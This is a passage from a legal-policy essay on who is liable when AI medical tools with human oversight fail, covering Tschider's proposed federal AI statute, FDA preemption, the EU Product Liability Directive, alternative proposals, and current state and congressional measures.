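Tschider objects that preemption assumes a thorough review, but that the FDA can't foresee every hazard of a system that is opaque and may keep changing. Patients then lose most of their right to sue and get less protection in return than Congress expected. She suggests that before dismissing a claim, courts look at how the FDA actually reviewed the device, including whether it examined the software separately from the hardware.

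A human in the loop can also affect the preemption defence. Tschider describes QuantX, an AI tool that looks for breast cancer on scans. Because a radiologist must validate each diagnosis, the FDA considered the risk lower and reviewed the tool less comprehensively. If the FDA treated the brain-bleed tool the same way, the radiologist's role would give its developer lighter scrutiny before release and someone else to blame in court. But preemption is strongest for the devices that the FDA reviews most thoroughly, so the lighter review should weaken that defence.

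Evidence from actual lawsuits is thin. Mello and Neel Guha, then a student in law and computer science at Stanford, reviewed software injury cases from inside and outside healthcare. According to Dinerstein, in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?*, they examined 51 cases with a human in the loop and found three main groups:

| What went wrong | Whom patients may sue | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
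| Defective software for managing care | The developer, and the hospital that chose or maintained the software | Courts hesitate to apply product liability to software |
| A doctor followed a wrong recommendation | The doctor | Deciding when a doctor should have known that the output was unreliable for this patient |
| Software in a medical device malfunctioned | The doctor, the hospital and the developer | Identifying a specific design defect, and possibly preemption |

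The brain-bleed case belongs mainly in the second row. Stanford HAI reports that Mello expects tools with a person in the loop to expose hospitals and clinicians to more liability, because a lawyer can connect the error to what that person did. She also expects that a bad but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because it's harder to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. Both predictions support Tschider's argument, and the second is worrying because fewer lawsuits would reward developers for opacity. Dinerstein, a former vascular surgeon, writes that courts rarely, if ever, find software at fault when a human oversees it, but he gives no figures.

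At least one case, *Lowe v. Cerner*, is an exception to the pattern. Patients claimed that a confusing screen in drug-management software had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't. The doctors were in the loop and made the mistake, yet the court found the claim against the software's maker viable. As in the Tesla case, the plaintiffs argued that the product's design had helped cause the human error.

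Medicine also differs from driving in who bears the loss. Tschider warns that when the maker escapes liability, the injured person bears the cost. The brain-bleed patient, though, may well get compensation from the radiologist or the hospital. The objection still applies to the developer, which pays nothing and so has less reason to fix the tool. The patient is worst off if the bleed was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, because her malpractice claim would then probably fail, leaving only her claims against the developer.

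### When software counts as a product

Some of these obstacles are getting smaller. Tschider noted a 2023 ruling in which a federal court in California applied product liability to social media sites. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Both were early rulings that let a case continue, and courts in other states may disagree. The Tesla verdict doesn't settle whether software itself is a product, because a car is a product whatever software it runs.

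The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that it also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with evidence in other kinds of claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

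For a European patient with a missed brain bleed, these rules would remove much of the difficulty Tschider describes. She wouldn't have to argue about whether the tool is a product, and she might not have to explain why it failed. Under the directive, a third party's mistake also doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If the tool was defective and helped cause the harm, its developer would owe her just as much even if the radiologist had also missed the bleed.

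## Tschider's proposed statute and the alternatives

Better rules for lawsuits help only after somebody is hurt, so Tschider also wants a federal statute that changes how companies build AI. Its central rule would bar developers from counting on a human in the loop when they assess a product's risks or design its safety measures, so the product would have to be safe enough without supervision. The only exception would be for developers who show that they designed the system comprehensively for human use. Tschider offers the statute as a starting point for discussion, and many details are still open.

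### What the developer would have to show

Tschider takes her test from research on human-computer collaboration. The person and the AI need different tasks, and each must be able to track where the other is in the process. The developer must look for possible malfunctions in advance and address them by warning users, training users or changing the design. Nobody can foresee every malfunction, so the developer has done enough once it can show that the interface lets a person notice the high-risk ones and avoid harm. The AI should also adapt as the two work together, which is hard to reconcile with a locked medical device.

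The requirement that the AI and the human do different tasks fits medicine poorly, because safety there often comes from two people doing the same task, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. If an AI tool and a radiologist both check a CT scan for bleeding, that overlap would count against the developer under a strict reading of the test. The developer could instead have the tool move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list and leave the diagnosis to her, but then the hospital would lose a second opinion.

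Tschider doesn't say how well the supervisor has to perform. Experiments like the one on knee scans could provide evidence, but a regulator would still have to decide whether resisting two thirds of the AI's errors is enough. That decision should probably depend on how the remaining errors affect patients.

### The agency and the companies' duties

A new agency, the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Administration, would write binding rules, investigate complaints and audit developers. It could audit firms at random or on a schedule based on their products' risks or their profits. It wouldn't license products before sale, because Tschider thinks that AI is too varied for one agency to approve and that certification would slow innovation and burden start-ups. The FDA would keep reviewing medical devices, and the new agency's experts could advise it.

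The statute would treat companies differently according to how much they can find out about the AI:

| Who | Main duty | When they are liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | Design, train and test the AI for its expected uses and users | When a breach of duty causes harm |
| Acquirer, which takes over another company's AI | The same as the developer's | The same as the developer |
| AI licensee, such as a hospital | Assess the AI's risks and record the findings | For risks it knew about and accepted, or for all risks if it made no assessment |
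| Individual user | None under the statute | Only for reckless or intentional conduct, under ordinary tort law |

Tschider's statute would require developers to have an internal review board, like those that oversee medical experiments. If a product affects people directly, its users could sit on a similar board that reviews how well the design suits them. Each developer would also name a leader responsible for AI safety and keep its design documents, including those for rejected designs, for at least ten years after release. Developers couldn't use legal privilege to keep their decisions about risk out of court.

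Every AI product would go on a public register with its intended uses and a contact address. Developers of complex systems, such as neural networks, would also have to host a working version that anyone could test. Tschider hopes that security researchers, competitors and the public would find faults before anyone was hurt. Developers of simpler systems that competitors could copy by reverse engineering would only need to provide a page for questions and reports.

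The agency could fine companies that broke the rules. Tschider calls it an open question whether injured people should also be able to sue under the statute, but she argues that they should, because lawsuits compensate victims and reveal things that regulators miss. The statute would define all AI as a product. Courts would treat a design defect as foreseeable if it arose in one of the product's registered uses. A plaintiff could describe a safer design in general terms until receiving the developer's documents, and wouldn't have to describe one at all if the developer had broken a statutory duty, for example by skipping a risk assessment.

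Tschider would rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer responsibility from the kind of accident that happened, to make causation easier to prove. Her proposal would also stop courts from enforcing contract terms that limit the developer's liability, or accepting the defence that the user had assumed the risk.

If Congress won't pass the statute, Tschider wants courts to treat AI as a product even when it isn't part of a physical device, and to be more flexible about alternative designs. She also wants them to make companies hand over confidential information, with suitable protection, and to demand the most from those with the most control over the AI. But courts can't audit a developer before anyone is hurt, so these changes would improve design only through the threat of damages.

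### The brain-bleed case under these rules

The developer of the brain-bleed tool would have to assess it as though nobody read the scans afterwards. If the tool misses one bleed in twenty, then without a radiologist those patients might all go home untreated. The developer would have to improve the tool or show that radiologists who use it catch enough of the bleeds it misses, and a line in the manual telling radiologists to read every scan wouldn't be enough.

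If the developer had skipped this work, the patient's lawsuit would be much easier. She could rely on the breach of duty and wouldn't need to describe a safer design. The developer couldn't call the missed bleed unforeseeable, because finding bleeds is the tool's registered use. The developer's records would probably show how many examples of small bleeds it had used to train the tool.

Her case would be weaker if the developer had followed every rule. Even a well-designed detector misses some bleeds, so a miss doesn't prove that anything malfunctioned. *Res ipsa loquitur* wouldn't help much, because it is meant for accidents that rarely happen unless somebody is at fault. She would probably still have to propose a safer design, though she would have better access to the developer's records.

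The hospital would have had to assess the tool before using it. If it found that the tool was weak on small bleeds and used it anyway, it would be responsible for that risk. If it made no assessment, it would have accepted every risk, which is harsh on a small hospital that has nobody qualified to assess the tool.

### Problems with the proposal

It's unclear whether the statute would protect the radiologist. Tschider writes that "individual AI users" wouldn't be liable for negligence, but she seems to mean consumers, since she describes them as people whom AI may harm and gives a driver as an example. If the protection covered doctors and replaced malpractice law, the patient would lose the claim that's easiest to prove. If it didn't, the radiologist would still be the easiest person to sue. Congress could keep malpractice claims but let the radiologist recover part of the damages from a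 developer whose design contributed to her mistake.

Preemption is another problem, because a thorough FDA review could still block a patient's claims under state law. Congress could avoid this by creating a federal right to sue that survives FDA review, but Tschider doesn't propose one. She would also leave enforcement to the FDA where the agency already has a well-developed system. Patients might therefore gain less from the statute than people injured by other kinds of AI.

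Public hosting would put trade secrets at risk. A competitor could send a hosted system thousands of inputs and use the answers to train a copy. Tschider sees a benefit in letting competitors study each other's AI and build better products, but a company that expected this might not release its product. Hosting would also be less useful for a brain-bleed detector than for a chatbot, because few people have CT scans to test the detector with or could tell whether its answers were right.

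Tschider wouldn't exempt small companies, since they can also make dangerous AI. She would let them combine the AI leader's job with another, such as privacy or quality management, but they would still have to pay for boards, testing and records. A start-up may close long before the ten years are up. If another company buys its AI, the buyer takes over its duties, but otherwise there may be no records and nobody to sue. She mentions possibly requiring insurance for high-risk AI, which would at least leave some money for the victims.

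She is also inconsistent about strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. When she introduces the proposal, she says it "avoids strict liability", but she later recommends strict liability for unlocked AI and for defined high-risk products. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is to treat design-defect claims as the normal rule and strict liability as an exception. The exception makes sense for unlocked AI, because a product that has changed since release may no longer match the design a court would examine. But the exception could be large. If brain-bleed detectors counted as high-risk, for example, their developers might have to pay for harm even if they had tested the detectors carefully.

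### Other proposals

Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers about the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to supply the judgement that software lacks and expect to get the best of both, though the two can also make each other worse. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and found that Boeing had left important information about the system out of the pilots' training materials.

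Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide what the person is there to do, and then to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. American railway rules already do this in detail. A system that stops trains automatically must promptly show the operator what it did and why, and its messages may use no more than seven colours. The US nuclear regulator's guidelines on such matters are 563 pages long.

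Tschider would ask for many of the same things, but only from developers who want to rely on a human. She thinks rules centred on the human in the loop may not make products safer overall. Her approach spares regulators from having to foresee every role a person might play, because the developer has to prove that the role works.

But a developer can't fix everything that makes a supervisor ineffective. Crootof and colleagues describe state rules that require American doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. Doctors who prescribe to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution, which gives them a strong reason to obey the algorithm even when it's wrong. A better interface wouldn't remove that threat. Crootof and colleagues' approach also allows for human roles unrelated to safety. They accept that regulating this closely is expensive,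 and that it may sometimes be better not to have a human in the loop.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes that a government agency justify using an algorithm before adopting it. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need empirical evidence that this will work. A welfare office, for example, couldn't just promise that a caseworker would check every decision. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

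Like Tschider, Green doesn't assume that oversight works, but his test comes before use and also covers whether the government should use an algorithm at all. That suits welfare or policing, where people often can't choose another provider. But a public vote on each hospital's scan-reading software would probably be slow, and most voters would know little about the subject.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes furthest in the other direction. She argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it does better than people, and she would sometimes forbid human intervention. She thinks lawmakers judge AI by its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on accuracy, access, opacity, how easily errors can be found, the prospects for improvement, and liability. In 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required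 a safety driver in self-driving trucks. Lobel agrees with the veto because a driver's override could make the roads less safe.

Tschider has support from the finding that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. Her own evidence is less convincing. She cites a finding that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but that figure doesn't show how many of them a self-driving car would avoid, or what new crashes it would cause. She also gives the example of aircraft that are allowed to fly just 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot. But the pilots are still in the cockpit and can take over, so they are in the loop as Tschider defines it.

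Lobel's and Tschider's views are more alike than they seem, since both want to know how well a system works without a supervisor. If a brain-bleed detector worked well on its own and beat radiologists in careful trials, Tschider would let the hospital keep the radiologist, while Lobel might want the law to remove her. But a duty to use AI would be unfair to patients unless they had a practical way to sue the developer, and Lobel's short essay doesn't explain how they could.

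### Rules in Europe, California and Utah

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act treats this oversight as a way of reducing risk. Tschider starts from nearly the opposite assumption, and would let developers rely on human oversight only after they had shown that it works.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. Organisations that used the AI only had to follow the maker's instructions, and had no duty to train supervisors or prevent fatigue. The final Act partly fixes this in Article 26, which requires these organisations to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 has not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. An amendment that came into force in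 July 2026 postponed it to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI in deciding whether care is medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional can decide to deny, delay or reduce care on that ground. But the law doesn't make insurers prove that their reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. A doctor could satisfy the wording by approving hundreds of recommended refusals a day with little or no scrutiny.

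A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 moves doctors out of the loop in stages. An AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample, which resembles the random audits that Price recommends.

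The design also limits the danger, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. That restriction works whether or not the reviewing doctor is paying attention, so it's the kind of safety measure Tschider prefers. The weak point is the small number of patients. Even if none of the first 500 has a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner.

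### Bills in Congress

The American bill closest to Tschider's proposal is the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* (2025), or AI LEAD Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the bill, developers would be liable for negligent design, which includes poor data selection, training, testing and auditing. Tschider's humans outside the loop do this work. The bill also includes strict liability for defective systems, but it does not adopt her distinction between locked and unlocked AI.

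A hospital or other organisation that uses an AI system would be liable if it substantially modified or misused the system, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937*. If misuse included a radiologist's failure to follow the manual, the developer could again shift the blame to the people using its product. The bill would override conflicting state laws but let states give people more protection.

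Senators from both parties support the bill, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, where it went after its introduction in September 2025.

Congress has since taken up other versions of the idea. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, that could include laws like SB 1120. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The brain-bleed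 patient would be one such third party.
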